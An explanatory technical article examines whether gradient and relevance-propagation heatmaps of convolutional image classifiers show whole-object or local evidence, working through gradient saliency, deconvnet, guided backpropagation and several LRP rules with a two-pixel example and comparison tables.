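# Do gradient and relevance heatmaps of image classifiers show whole-object evidence or local features?

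## The claim that a continuous backward pass reveals the whole object

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a label, such as "car" or "tennis ball". Many classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why a particular picture received its label. A heatmap is an attempt to explain one such classification. It gives every input pixel a score for its part in the classification, and it usually appears as a colour image with the high scores in red.

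Different heatmap methods can produce very different results for the same picture and the same network. Some heatmaps look like scattered noise, while others trace the shape of an animal or a car. One explanation from 2015 attributes the difference to how each method sends its signal backward through the network. It holds that a rule with abrupt on/off jumps highlights local details, while a rule without jumps highlights the whole object.

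### From pixels to a class score and back

The networks are convolutional. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the standard design. Each layer slides a set of small learned filters over the output of the layer below, producing one map per filter, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A rectifier (ReLU) then replaces every value z in these maps with max(0, z), which sets negative values to zero. Some layers add max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. In the paper's own network, the first layer applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels to a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and the pooling windows measure 3 by 3. After five convolutional layers, fully connected layers combine the resulting maps into one number for each of 1,000 classes.

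That number is the class score. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities, but heatmap methods often start from the raw score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw score to generate a typical image of a class, since the probability of "car" can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

A backward pass starts at the score of one class and sends a signal down through the layers to the pixels. The most familiar case is backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks. Its signal is the derivative, the rate at which the score changes when a value lower down changes slightly. Simonyan and colleagues used the size of this derivative at each pixel as a heatmap. This is usually called gradient saliency, though some papers use the term sensitivity analysis. High values mark the pixels where a small change moves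 the score the most.

The 2015 argument depends on how the rectifier responds to small changes in its input, z. If z was positive during the forward pass, a small change passes through unaltered. If z was negative, a small change leaves the output at zero. The gradient rule therefore multiplies the backward signal by a factor of 1 or 0, called the mask. When z moves from just below zero to just above it, the mask jumps from 0 to 1.

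Two other methods replace the gradient rule. The deconvnet of Zeiler and Fergus ignores the sign of z and instead sets negative values of the backward signal to zero, a step known as backward rectification. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backward instead of a derivative. LRP divides each unit's share of the score among the units below it in proportion to their contributions, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. The pixel scores then add up, at least approximately, to the class score, with positive values as evidence for the class and negative values as evidence against it.

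### The argument of 2015

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, compared these three methods by destroying the regions that each heatmap ranked highest and recording how far the score fell. LRP did best. To account for the result they offered several theoretical reasons, one of which concerns continuity. It runs as follows:

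1. The mask is a discontinuous factor. Multiplying by it makes the backward mapping "discontinuous, and consequently strongly local", so a gradient heatmap should contain mostly local features and few global ones.
2. Deconvnet passes its signal through the function max(0, ·), which has no jump. This continuity lets it capture more global features, which can in principle represent evidence for the whole object.
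3. LRP does not multiply its signal by a discontinuous function either, so its heatmaps also favour global features.

In their example of a car, the local features are those that make a given car look more or less like a car, and the global features are "all the features that compose a given car". Gradient saliency therefore counts as discontinuous in this argument, unlike deconvnet and LRP.

The wording is appropriately cautious ("expected", "in principle", "favor"), because no derivation connects a jump in the backward rule to the number of object parts in the heatmap. Samek and colleagues also did not measure how much of each object the heatmaps covered. They based their remark that deconvnet and LRP capture more global features on looking at heatmaps for eight images from each of three data sets.

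A linear classifier shows that whole-object coverage does not follow from continuity. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so its gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every image and therefore continuous. If only five weights are nonzero, the heatmap marks only five pixels. A discontinuous gradient can also cover the whole image. If the score is the larger of two weighted sums, each with nonzero weights across the whole image, the gradient jumps where one sum overtakes the other, but it covers the whole image on both sides of the jump. Continuity and coverage may still be linked in trained networks, but that would be an empirical regularity and would need its own evidence.

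In the journal version, *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned* (online August 2016; *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, November 2017), Samek, Binder and colleagues still call the gradient's backward mapping discontinuous "and consequently strongly local". They also keep the step about LRP almost word for word. But they drop the sentence saying that continuity lets deconvnet capture global features, and with it the prediction that gradient heatmaps consist mostly of local ones. For deconvnet, they keep only the observation that its rectification is continuous.

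A new section in the journal version lists six desirable properties of heatmaps, and "global" and "continuous" are now separate entries. LRP has the global property, deconvnet has it "to some extent", and gradient saliency lacks it. The reason given in that entry is that a derivative shows how a pixel's colour would have to change to raise or lower the score, but does not directly show whether a region holds evidence for the class. This explanation does not mention the mask. In the example, a picture of a scooter, the gradient is large on the empty street because painting motorbike-like structures there would raise the score. The "local" heatmap here spreads over more of the picture than the "global" one.

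### Two meanings of "local" and "global"

The scooter and the car pull apart because the argument joins two distinctions under one pair of words.

One sense of "local" is about coverage, the share of the object's pixels or parts that a heatmap highlights. A map that marks only a car's headlamp is local in this sense, and one that marks the wheels, windows and bonnet is global. Simonyan and colleagues noticed that gradient saliency might catch only the most discriminative part of an object. To locate whole objects, they used colour-based segmentation to extend the highlighted area to the rest.

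The other distinction is whether the pixel scores divide up the class score itself or only describe its response to tiny changes. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) define the two kinds of attribution in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. A local attribution describes how the output responds to infinitesimal changes around the actual input, while a global attribution describes a feature's effect on the output relative to a baseline, such as an input of zero.

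They explain the difference between sensitivity and contribution with an investment example. Suppose capital after ten years is C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would add more to the final capital if it went into the second. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributed $105,000 of the final capital and the second $10,000. The first investment therefore accounts for more of the final capital, even though the second is still the better place for an extra dollar.

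In a network, the gap can be even wider. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. On the flat part the derivative is zero, although the input is responsible for the entire rise. Bach and colleagues had made a related objection when they introduced LRP. They argued that the derivative at an image has no direct relationship to the score at that image, and that following it may lead to a nearby peak instead of the classifier's decision boundary. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) write in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that sensitivity analysis answers "what makes this image more/less a car?" but leaves open the more basic question of what makes it a car.

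The 2015 car example compares two different properties. "What makes a given car look more/less like a car" concerns how the score responds to changes, while "all the features that compose a given car" concerns how much of the car the heatmap covers. A gradient heatmap could show that the score responds to tiny changes in every part of the car, and an exact division of the score could assign nearly all of it to one headlamp.

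The second distinction does not depend on the mask. A derivative describes the effect of tiny changes in any network, even one without rectifiers. Gradient × input, which multiplies the signed derivative by the pixel value, keeps the mask, yet Ancona and colleagues class it as global. Deconvnet has no mask, but Samek and colleagues themselves say that no formula connects its pixel scores to the classifier's output.

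| Method | Mask at the rectifier | What the pixel scores stand for | Coverage, as argued in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Yes | Response of the score to tiny changes | Mostly local features |
| Gradient × input | Yes | Estimated contribution relative to a zero input | Not discussed |
| Deconvnet | No | No formula links them to the score | More global features, in principle |
| LRP | None, according to Samek and colleagues | Shares of the score | Favours global features |

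*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts the definitions of Ancona and colleagues and advises comparing the two kinds of attribution separately, because they capture different aspects of the function. Samek and colleagues concede that sensitivity analysis "targets a slightly different problem" from LRP. If LRP then beats gradient saliency at finding the pixels that contribute to the score, the difference in target may explain the result without any difference in coverage.

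In a third usage, now common in surveys, "local" means about one prediction and "global" means about the model as a whole. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) labels gradient saliency local in this sense, and labels SHAP, which can also summarise a feature's role over many predictions, both local and global. Every heatmap of a single image, including LRP's, is local in this sense, so the usage has no bearing on the 2015 argument.

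Experiments differ in which of the two senses they can test. Destroying the highlighted regions tests whether those pixels matter to the score, but it does not measure coverage, since a map that ranks a few decisive patches first can do very well. Comparing a heatmap with a hand-drawn outline or labelled parts measures coverage, but cannot show whether the classifier used the pixels. Replacing the mask with a soft gate, a factor that moves gradually between 0 and 1, can isolate the effect of the jump on coverage if the rest of the method stays the same. Changing the target class helps show what the scores mean. If the heatmap for "dog" looks the same as the heatmap for "car", its wide coverage is not evidence for either. Experiments on the classifier itself, for example with rearranged image parts, test neither sense directly, but they do establish how much coverage a faithful heatmap should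 have.

### Why full coverage is not the goal

Samek and colleagues warn in the same paper that a heatmap is not a segmentation mask, which separates the object's pixels from the rest. In their example of a handwritten 3, one heatmap colours the whole digit evenly but explains nothing about the classification, because the highlighted pixels alone do not suffice to tell a 3 from an 8 or a 9. They prefer a heatmap that marks the horizontal bar in the middle and the gap on the left, where an 8 would have strokes.

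The gap is evidence although it contains no ink. When Samek and colleagues ran LRP for the label 9 on such a digit, the gap at the upper left counted against the label, since a 9 closes its loop there, and the gap at the lower left counted in its favour. (This works only if blank pixels have a value other than zero, because LRP makes a pixel's share proportional to its value times a weight.)

Context can count in the same way. The journal version mentions the texture of water behind a boat, and adds that a small detail such as an eye may carry as much information as a much larger surface. The 2015 text describes a bicycle whose wheels and handlebar are out of sight, where the presence of a cyclist may support the label. A good heatmap should therefore not always show global evidence in the sense of the car example, meaning all the features that make up the object, and when it does, it may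 need to show other evidence too. Samek and colleagues also want heatmaps to be as sparse as possible, highlighting only the relevant parts. This is consistent with their hope for whole-object evidence only where the classifier uses the whole object.

### What the argument needs

For the argument to hold, four questions need a favourable answer.

- Are deconvnet and LRP really free of on/off factors? Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP with the ε-rule, one of the variants in the 2015 comparison, equals gradient × input in networks whose only nonlinearities are rectifiers, as long as the stabilising term ε is negligible. In that case the mask is still there. Max pooling raises a similar doubt. The gradient, deconvnet and the original LRP all send the signal to the position that won each pooling window, and the winner can change abruptly. Montavon and colleagues recommend a proportional rule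 for pooling layers because it keeps the explanation continuous.
- Does the jump in the mask reduce coverage? The three methods differ in much besides continuity, including what they do with negative signals and whether they conserve the score, so a comparison of their finished heatmaps cannot settle this.
- Are the outlines in the fuller heatmaps evidence for the class? *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) argues that deconvnet essentially performs a partial recovery of the input image. A picture of a car recovered in this way would show the whole car whether or not the network had used it.
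- Does the classifier rely on the whole object in the first place? Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. The label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but when it hid the dog's face and left the ball visible, the network answered "tennis ball". If one part of the object can decide the label, a heatmap that lights up the entire dog may be less faithful than one that marks the face.

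## How each method passes a signal back through a rectifier

The formulas confirm Samek and colleagues' claim that deconvnet does not use the gradient's mask. They also show how LRP can include the mask even though its description omits the rectifier.

### A network with two pixels

A unit j in any layer adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, the bias bⱼ:

zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ

Here aᵢ is the output of unit i in the layer below (or a pixel value, in the lowest layer), and wᵢⱼ is the weight on its connection to unit j. The product aᵢwᵢⱼ is the contribution of i to j. The rectifier then outputs aⱼ = max(0, zⱼ). A convolutional layer follows the same formula, but most of its weights are zero and many of the others are copies of one another.

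A network with two pixels and one hidden unit is enough to compare the methods. The pixels have values 1 and 0.9, and the unit has weights 1 and −1 and no bias. The pixels' contributions, 1 and −0.9, nearly cancel, so the unit is only just active, with z = 0.1. It outputs 0.1, and with an output weight of 1, the class score is also 0.1.

### Gradient saliency and gradient × input

The gradient rule alternates between two steps. Write gⱼ for the signal that reaches the rectifier of unit j from above, and hⱼ for the signal that leaves it on the way down. The first step applies the mask, written 1[zⱼ > 0], and the second sends the result through the weights:

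hⱼ = 1[zⱼ > 0] · gⱼ

gᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼhⱼ

In the example, the signal starts as 1 at the score, and the output weight leaves it at 1. The mask is 1 because z = 0.1 is positive, and multiplying by the two weights then gives (1, −1). Brightening the first pixel raises the score, and brightening the second lowers it at the same rate.

Gradient saliency discards the signs of the derivatives, so both pixels in the example get a value of 1. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute derivative across a pixel's three colour channels. Samek and colleagues also tried the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives. The forward pass affects the result only through the masks and the pooling switches (the record of which position won each max-pooling window). The method does not conserve the total. In the example, the score is 0.1, but the signed derivatives add up to 0 and their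 absolute values to 2.

Gradient × input, or xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ for a score f, gives (1, −0.9). According to Ancona and colleagues, multiplying by the pixel value was first used to make heatmaps sharper. It also changes the total to 0.1, which equals the score.

The match follows from how the score scales. In a rectifier network without biases, doubling every pixel value doubles every z and leaves every mask unchanged, so the score doubles too. For any function that scales this way, the products of inputs and derivatives add up to the function's value. The model doesn't have to be linear, although Sarpong and Commey (2026) list that as a condition for gradient × input to add up to the score in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Biases break the match because they stay the same when the pixels double.

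### Deconvnet and guided backpropagation

Deconvnet uses the same step through the weights and the same pooling switches as the gradient. As Simonyan and colleagues pointed out, the two methods differ only at the rectifier, where deconvnet applies backward rectification:

hⱼ = max(0, gⱼ)

The signal reaching the hidden unit in the example is 1, so it passes unchanged, and the weights again give (1, −1). Deconvnet's rule doesn't depend on the pixel values, so it would give this result for any two pixels. Samek and colleagues likewise conclude that, for whole networks without pooling layers, deconvnet shows average salient features rather than explaining the particular image.

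Suppose we add a second hidden unit with weights 1 and −2 and an output weight of 1. Its z is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so it outputs zero and the score remains 0.1. The gradient stays at (1, −1) because the mask blocks the new unit. Deconvnet doesn't apply this mask, so it gives (2, −3), and its heatmap includes the pattern of a unit that contributed nothing to the score.

Guided backpropagation applies both the mask and backward rectification:

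hⱼ = 1[zⱼ > 0] · max(0, gⱼ)

Guided backpropagation passes a signal back through a unit only if the unit was active and the signal is positive. The result is (1, −1) with either one hidden unit or two. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) notes that other researchers reinvented this rule under the name DeSaliNet. Sarpong and Commey say that both guided backpropagation and deconvnet suppress negative gradients in addition to doing what standard backpropagation does, but this is true only of guided backpropagation.

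Backward rectification removes negative signals. With an output weight of −1, the single hidden unit from the earlier example gives a score of −0.1, and the signal that reaches the rectifier on the backward pass is −1. The gradient becomes (−1, 1), and gradient × input becomes (−1, 0.9). Deconvnet and guided backpropagation set the negative signal to zero, so both return (0, 0).

The blank heatmap omits evidence both for and against the class. The first pixel is evidence against the class because it activates a unit that lowers the class score, and the second is evidence for the class because it suppresses that unit. Backward rectification removes both effects because each passes through the same negative signal.

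The second pixel keeps its −1 in the earlier results only because no rectifier lies between the pixels and the hidden unit's weights. In a deeper network, a lower rectifier would set that −1 to zero before it could cancel any positive signal further down. Samek and colleagues add that deconvnet does not normalise its signal from layer to layer, so a few large values can dominate the heatmap. Neither deconvnet nor guided backpropagation conserves the signal's total.

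The rule can also apply to only part of a network. Arras and colleagues tested each method in two versions. One applies the method's rule at every rectifier, and the other applies it only at rectifiers in the convolutional layers and uses the ordinary gradient elsewhere. Results reported for "deconvnet" in two papers may therefore come from different backward passes.

### The LRP rules

LRP assigns each unit j a part of the score, called its relevance, Rⱼ. In the example, the hidden unit is the output's only input, so it receives all of the 0.1. The rules differ in how they divide a unit's relevance among the units below it. The figures that follow come from applying each rule at the hidden unit only.

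The plain proportional rule is called LRP-0:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

The first pixel contributed 1 to a z of 0.1, so its share is ten times the hidden unit's relevance, or 1. The second pixel's share is minus nine times the relevance, or −0.9. The two shares still add up to 0.1. Negative relevance passes through in the same way, so an output weight of −1 reverses both signs.

Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many different rules can satisfy, so conservation alone would not lead to this result. One rule they mention divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the example, it would give the pixels about 0.053 and 0.047, which also add up to 0.1, even though the second pixel lowered the score. Bach and colleagues consider such a rule unrealistic for many problems because every pixel receives the sign of the total.

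The ε-rule adds a small constant to the size of the denominator, to keep the shares from exploding when contributions cancel:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

With ε = 0.1, the denominator grows from 0.1 to 0.2, and the pixel scores fall to (0.5, −0.45). They add up to 0.05, so the constant has absorbed half of the relevance. Applying the rule at the output as well would halve the scores again. Samek and colleagues used ε = 0.01 and ε = 100, which here would give about (0.91, −0.82) and (0.001, −0.0009). The overall shrinkage hardly affects a heatmap's colours, which depend on relative values. But a large ε suppresses weakly active units much more than strongly active ones, so the strongly active units dominate.

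The αβ-rule divides the relevance separately among positive and negative contributions. Writing (·)⁺ for the positive part of a contribution and (·)⁻ for the negative part, the version that Samek and colleagues used is:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ(aₖwₖⱼ)⁺ + β · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / Σₖ(aₖwₖⱼ)⁻) · Rⱼ, with α + β = 1

The 2015 paper sets α = 2 and β = −1, so the first pixel, which made the only positive contribution, receives 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, and the second, which made the only negative one, receives −0.1. Some papers put the minus sign in the formula instead. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) writes the two factors as 1 + β and −β, so its β = 1 is the same rule as β = −1 in the 2015 paper.

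The αβ-rule does not preserve the relative sizes of the positive and negative contributions. LRP-0 gives the pixels scores in the ratio of 10 to −9, which matches their contributions. With α = 2 and β = −1, the positive side always receives twice as much relevance as the negative side, even if the negative contributions are tiny. The rule also conserves total relevance only where a unit has contributions of both signs. At the output of the example, the only contribution is positive, so there is no negative contribution to take the −1 share, and applying the rule would double the relevance.

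The z+ rule sets α = 1 and β = 0, so only positive contributions receive anything:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ(aₖwₖⱼ)⁺ · Rⱼ

The result is (0.1, 0). Total relevance is conserved as long as every unit with relevance has at least one positive contribution. Arras and colleagues also include the positive part of the bias in the denominator, so the bias absorbs its share of the relevance.

With an output weight of −1, the z+ rule at the hidden unit gives (−0.1, 0), because the rule does not delete negative relevance. If the z+ rule is also applied at the output unit, the hidden unit receives no relevance because its contribution of −0.1 is negative. The output has no positive contributions, so the pass stops there. Like backward rectification, the z+ rule applied throughout a network therefore passes no signal along paths that begin with a negative output weight.

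The signed results for both output weights are:

| Method | Output weight 1, score 0.1 | Output weight −1, score −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, before gradient saliency drops the signs | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Gradient × input | (1, −0.9) | (−1, 0.9) |
| Deconvnet | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| LRP-0 | (1, −0.9) | (−1, 0.9) |
| ε-rule, ε = 0.1 | (0.5, −0.45) | (−0.5, 0.45) |
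| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = −1 | (0.2, −0.1) | (−0.2, 0.1) |
| z+ rule | (0.1, 0) | (−0.1, 0) |

Bach and colleagues justify LRP's use of the pooling switches by treating the maximum as the limit of a generalised mean, which raises the values in a window to a power p before averaging them. If a window holds the values 1 and 0.9, their proportional shares are about 53% and 47% for p = 1, and about 74% and 26% for p = 10. As p grows without limit, the larger value's share approaches 100%.

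| Method | Forward information besides pooling switches | Does negative signal survive the rectifier? | Is the total conserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Mask | Yes, but the heatmap drops the sign | No |
| Gradient × input | Mask and pixel values | Yes | Only without biases |
| Deconvnet | None | No | No |
| Guided backpropagation | Mask | No | No |
| LRP-0 | Activations | Yes | Yes, apart from any share the biases take |
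| ε-rule | Activations | Yes | No, ε absorbs part |
| αβ-rule | Activations | Yes | Where a unit has contributions of both signs |
| z+ rule | Activations | Yes, but negative contributions get no share | Where a unit has a positive contribution |

### Why LRP-0 equals gradient × input

The first table gives the same numbers for LRP-0 and gradient × input, in line with the equivalence Ancona and colleagues prove for rectifier networks. They credit earlier proofs from 2016 to Shrikumar and colleagues and Kindermans and colleagues. The proof goes down the network one layer at a time and shows that each unit's relevance equals its activation times the derivative of the score with respect to that activation, or Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ.

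1. At the top, the relevance is the score f. The derivative of the score with respect to itself is 1, so the relevance equals f × 1, as claimed.
2. Suppose the claim holds for all units j of some layer. Inserting aⱼgⱼ for Rⱼ in the LRP-0 formula gives Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ · (aⱼ / zⱼ) · gⱼ for the layer below.
3. The ratio aⱼ / zⱼ compares the output of a rectifier with its input. If zⱼ is positive, the two are equal and the ratio is 1. If zⱼ is negative, the output is zero and so is the ratio. The ratio is therefore the mask, 1[zⱼ > 0].
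4. This leaves Rᵢ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · 1[zⱼ > 0] · gⱼ. The sum is the gradient rule for gᵢ, so Rᵢ = aᵢgᵢ, and the claim holds one layer further down.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 back to the pixels gives each one a relevance of xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. The argument still holds with max pooling, since both methods send their whole signal to the position with the largest value.

The proof also explains why LRP-0 is more stable here than one would expect from its formula. Bach and colleagues introduced the ε-rule because shares can become arbitrarily large when zⱼ is close to zero. But the relevance of a barely active rectifier unit is small for the same reason that its zⱼ is small, and the two cancel. In the example, a relevance of 0.1 divided by a z of 0.1 is 1. Ancona and colleagues likewise note that the ratio in step 3 stays bounded even without a stabiliser.

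The ratio equals the derivative only for activation functions made of straight lines that meet at zero. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues mention another such function, the leaky rectifier, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. The ratio and derivative differ for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that outputs 0.5 for an input of zero. At z = 0.1 its output is about 0.525, so the ratio is about 5.25, while the derivative is only about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε-rule failed to produce meaningful heatmaps in networks with such functions because the scores were concentrated on a few features.

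### What happens to the biases

The equality holds only if the denominator zⱼ includes the bias. Bach and colleagues define LRP-0 this way, but in the formula Samek and colleagues print for the ε-rule, the denominator contains only the contributions.

Adding a bias of 0.4 to the example's hidden unit raises both z and the score to 0.5 but leaves gradient × input at (1, −0.9). LRP-0 gives the same two values if its denominator includes the bias. They sum to 0.1, and the other 0.4 goes to the bias. If the denominator leaves out the bias, it is only 0.1, and the pixels receive (5, −4.5). These values sum to the full 0.5 but are five times as large as gradient × input.

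So when biases are present, a rule can either match gradient × input or distribute the whole score among the pixels. Distributing the whole score makes the rule unstable again. If the contributions nearly cancel and a positive bias keeps the unit active, the denominator is close to zero while the relevance is not. If the contributions sum to a negative number and the bias alone keeps the unit active, the shares change sign, so a pixel that raised z receives negative relevance.

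Sarpong and Commey avoid the question by stating the equivalence only for networks without biases. They also describe FullGrad, which keeps gradient × input for the pixels and adds the bias terms separately. In the example, those terms would account for the missing 0.4.

### The mask inside LRP

Samek and colleagues write that LRP sends relevance through a nonlinearity while "ignoring the rectification operation". Arras and colleagues likewise describe the step through a rectifier as the identity, meaning that relevance passes through unchanged. Both descriptions are accurate for that step, but the rectifier has already had its effect during the forward pass. An inactive unit outputs zero, so it contributes zero to every unit above it. A rule that divides relevance in proportion to contributions therefore assigns it none, and masking the unit in the backward pass would change nothing.

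Bach and colleagues came close to saying this in the original paper. They observed that the activation function doesn't affect how a unit divides a fixed amount of relevance, but does affect the amount. In a rectifier network, it can reduce that amount to zero by switching the unit off. The second hidden unit in the deconvnet example has a z of −0.8, so LRP-0 and the gradient pass nothing back through it, while deconvnet does.

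LRP-0 agrees completely with the gradient here, since it also gives an active unit the factor 1. The ε-rule approaches this agreement when ε is small compared with the z values in the network, so a small ε hardly changes the heatmap. Bach and colleagues published the ε-rule and the αβ-rule in 2015, before the 2016 proofs of equivalence with gradient × input. For both reasons, the history that Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues give needs correcting. They present the two rules as a response to numerical instability and to this equivalence.

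The αβ-rule and the z+ rule differ from gradient × input. In their 2015 comparison, Samek and colleagues used the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = −1 for the variant labelled simply "LRP" in their figures, so the proof does not reduce their main result to a comparison of gradient saliency with gradient × input. The proof also does not cover mixtures of rules, such as one configuration in which Arras and colleagues used the ε-rule in the last three layers and the z+ rule in the rest.

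Inactive units still receive nothing under any of these rules, unless an implementation spreads the relevance absorbed by biases evenly over all units, as Bach and colleagues allow. The rules change how active units are treated. For a positive contribution, the z+ rule replaces the ratio aⱼ / zⱼ from step 3 with aⱼ divided by the sum of the positive contributions alone. In the two-pixel example, this gives 0.1 / 1 = 0.1, compared with a factor of 1 for the gradient, and the value falls further as z approaches zero.

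## Masking and three kinds of smoothness

If a barely active unit switches off, the gradient's signal through it drops abruptly from full strength to zero, while the z+ signal, which was already small, hardly changes. The 2015 argument rests on this kind of difference, but it does not say what has to change gradually for a method to count as continuous. There are three possibilities:

- Continuity in the backward signal: with the image fixed, a slightly different signal arriving from above produces a slightly different signal below.
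- Continuity in the image: a slightly different image produces a slightly different heatmap.
- Spatial smoothness: within one heatmap, neighbouring pixels have similar scores.

None of these is the same as coverage, which is what the argument draws its conclusion about.

### The mask jumps in z, not in the signal

The gradient's step at a rectifier is h = 1[z > 0] · g, where g is the backward signal and z is the forward input. For a fixed image, z is fixed, so the step multiplies g by either 1 or 0. It is therefore linear in g, and so continuous in g. It jumps only when z changes sign.

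Deconvnet's step, h = max(0, g), does not depend on z. It is continuous in g, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at g = 0.

Samek and colleagues are right that the mask is discontinuous and deconvnet's rectification is continuous, but the mask is a function of z and the rectification is a function of g. Both methods are continuous in g, and the gradient rule is the smoother of the two because it has no kink. The gradient rule does jump as z varies, while deconvnet is continuous in z only because its rule doesn't depend on z. The LRP rules are no smoother than the gradient rule in the signal they pass backward. Their shares depend only on the forward pass, so for a fixed image the rules are linear in the relevance, just as the gradient rule is linear in g.

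Pooling switches also jump. When one value in a max-pooling window overtakes another, the window's entire backward signal moves at once to the position of the new maximum. These switches are the only image information that shapes the pattern in a deconvnet heatmap, so as an image changes gradually, the pattern stays fixed until a switch flips, and then it jumps. Deconvnet is continuous in the image only without pooling, when the heatmap's pattern is the same for every image and only its overall strength can vary.

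### Moving the second pixel across the threshold

The two-pixel network shows what happens to each method when z changes sign. The first pixel has the value 1, and the hidden unit subtracts the second pixel from it. Raising the second pixel from 0.9 to 1.1 takes z from 0.1 to −0.1. The score falls gradually from 0.1 to zero and then stays there. With each rule again applied at the hidden unit only, the signed pixel scores are:

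| Method | Second pixel 0.9 | Second pixel 0.99 | Second pixel 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient × input and LRP-0 | (1, −0.9) | (1, −0.99) | (0, 0) |
| Deconvnet | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| ε-rule, ε = 0.1 | (0.5, −0.45) | (0.09, −0.09) | (0, 0) |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = −1 | (0.2, −0.1) | (0.02, −0.01) | (0, 0) |
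| z+ rule | (0.1, 0) | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0) |

The gradient and LRP-0 stay at about (1, −1) until the second pixel reaches 1, and then drop to zero. The ε-rule, the αβ-rule and the z+ rule also assign nothing to an inactive unit, but their pixel scores fall gradually and have already reached zero by the time the unit switches off. Deconvnet still returns (1, −1) after the unit has switched off and the score is zero.

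For the ε-rule, the factor that replaces the mask is z / (z + ε) when z is positive. This factor acts as a soft gate. It reaches one half at z = ε, so ε sets the gate's width. With a very small ε, the heatmap is mathematically continuous but changes almost as abruptly as a gradient heatmap.

A later variant, the γ-rule, multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before it divides the relevance. If a unit has no bias and its positive contributions sum to P, its gate is z / (z + γP), which reduces to the mask when γ is zero. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) describes the heatmaps at γ = 0 as typically noisy and identical to gradient × input, and reports more robust ones for larger γ, especially in the lower layers. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) interprets the γ-rule as a smooth variant of the chain rule, which backpropagation uses to compute gradients.

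Whether LRP is continuous therefore depends on the rule used. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) claims that LRP avoids explanation discontinuities because it does not rely on gradients. This is false for LRP-0 in a rectifier network, which Ancona and colleagues prove is equivalent to gradient × input.

Even the variant that Samek and colleagues labelled "LRP" has a jump, though not at z = 0. With α = 2 and β = −1, the negative contributions together receive minus the unit's relevance, however small they are. If the second pixel falls to 0.01, the scores are (1.98, −0.99). At zero, no negative contribution is left, and the scores become (2, 0). Gradient × input moves smoothly from (1, −0.01) to (1, 0) over the same range. A unit with hundreds of inputs will seldom lose its last negative contribution, so this jump probably matters less in practice than the mask. A small stabilising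 term in the denominator would also turn the jump into a steep slope.

### Whether continuity survives several layers

Montavon and colleagues treat continuity in the image as a quality that explanations should have: if two inputs are nearly equivalent, their explanations should be nearly equivalent too. They call this explanation continuity and measure its absence by the strongest variation of the heatmap R:

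max over x ≠ x′ of ‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

The numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in the pixel scores, and the denominator is the ordinary distance between the two images. In the two-pixel example, the gradient's scores change by a total of 2 across an arbitrarily small step at the threshold, so the ratio has no upper limit. If only the second pixel moves, the ratio near the threshold is 1 for the z+ rule and 3 for the αβ-rule. For the ε-rule, it approaches 2/ε, which is 20 for ε = 0.1 and 200 for ε = 0.01.

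Montavon and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that computes the larger of two non-negative pixels, max(x₁, x₂). Three hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁) and max(0, x₁ + x₂), and the output adds half of each. For pixels of 1 and 0.9, the hidden units output 0.1, 0 and 1.9, so the score is 0.05 + 0.95 = 1. Gradient × input assigns the whole score to the larger pixel, giving attributions of (1, 0). If the second pixel rises to 1.1, the attributions become (0, 1.1).

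The z+ rule instead gives the first hidden unit's 0.05 to the first pixel, its only positive input, and divides the third unit's 0.95 in proportion to the pixel values, into 0.5 and 0.45. The pixels' relevance is then (0.55, 0.45), and it becomes (0.5, 0.6) when the second pixel reaches 1.1. At the tie both pixels have 0.5, and the relevance does not jump.

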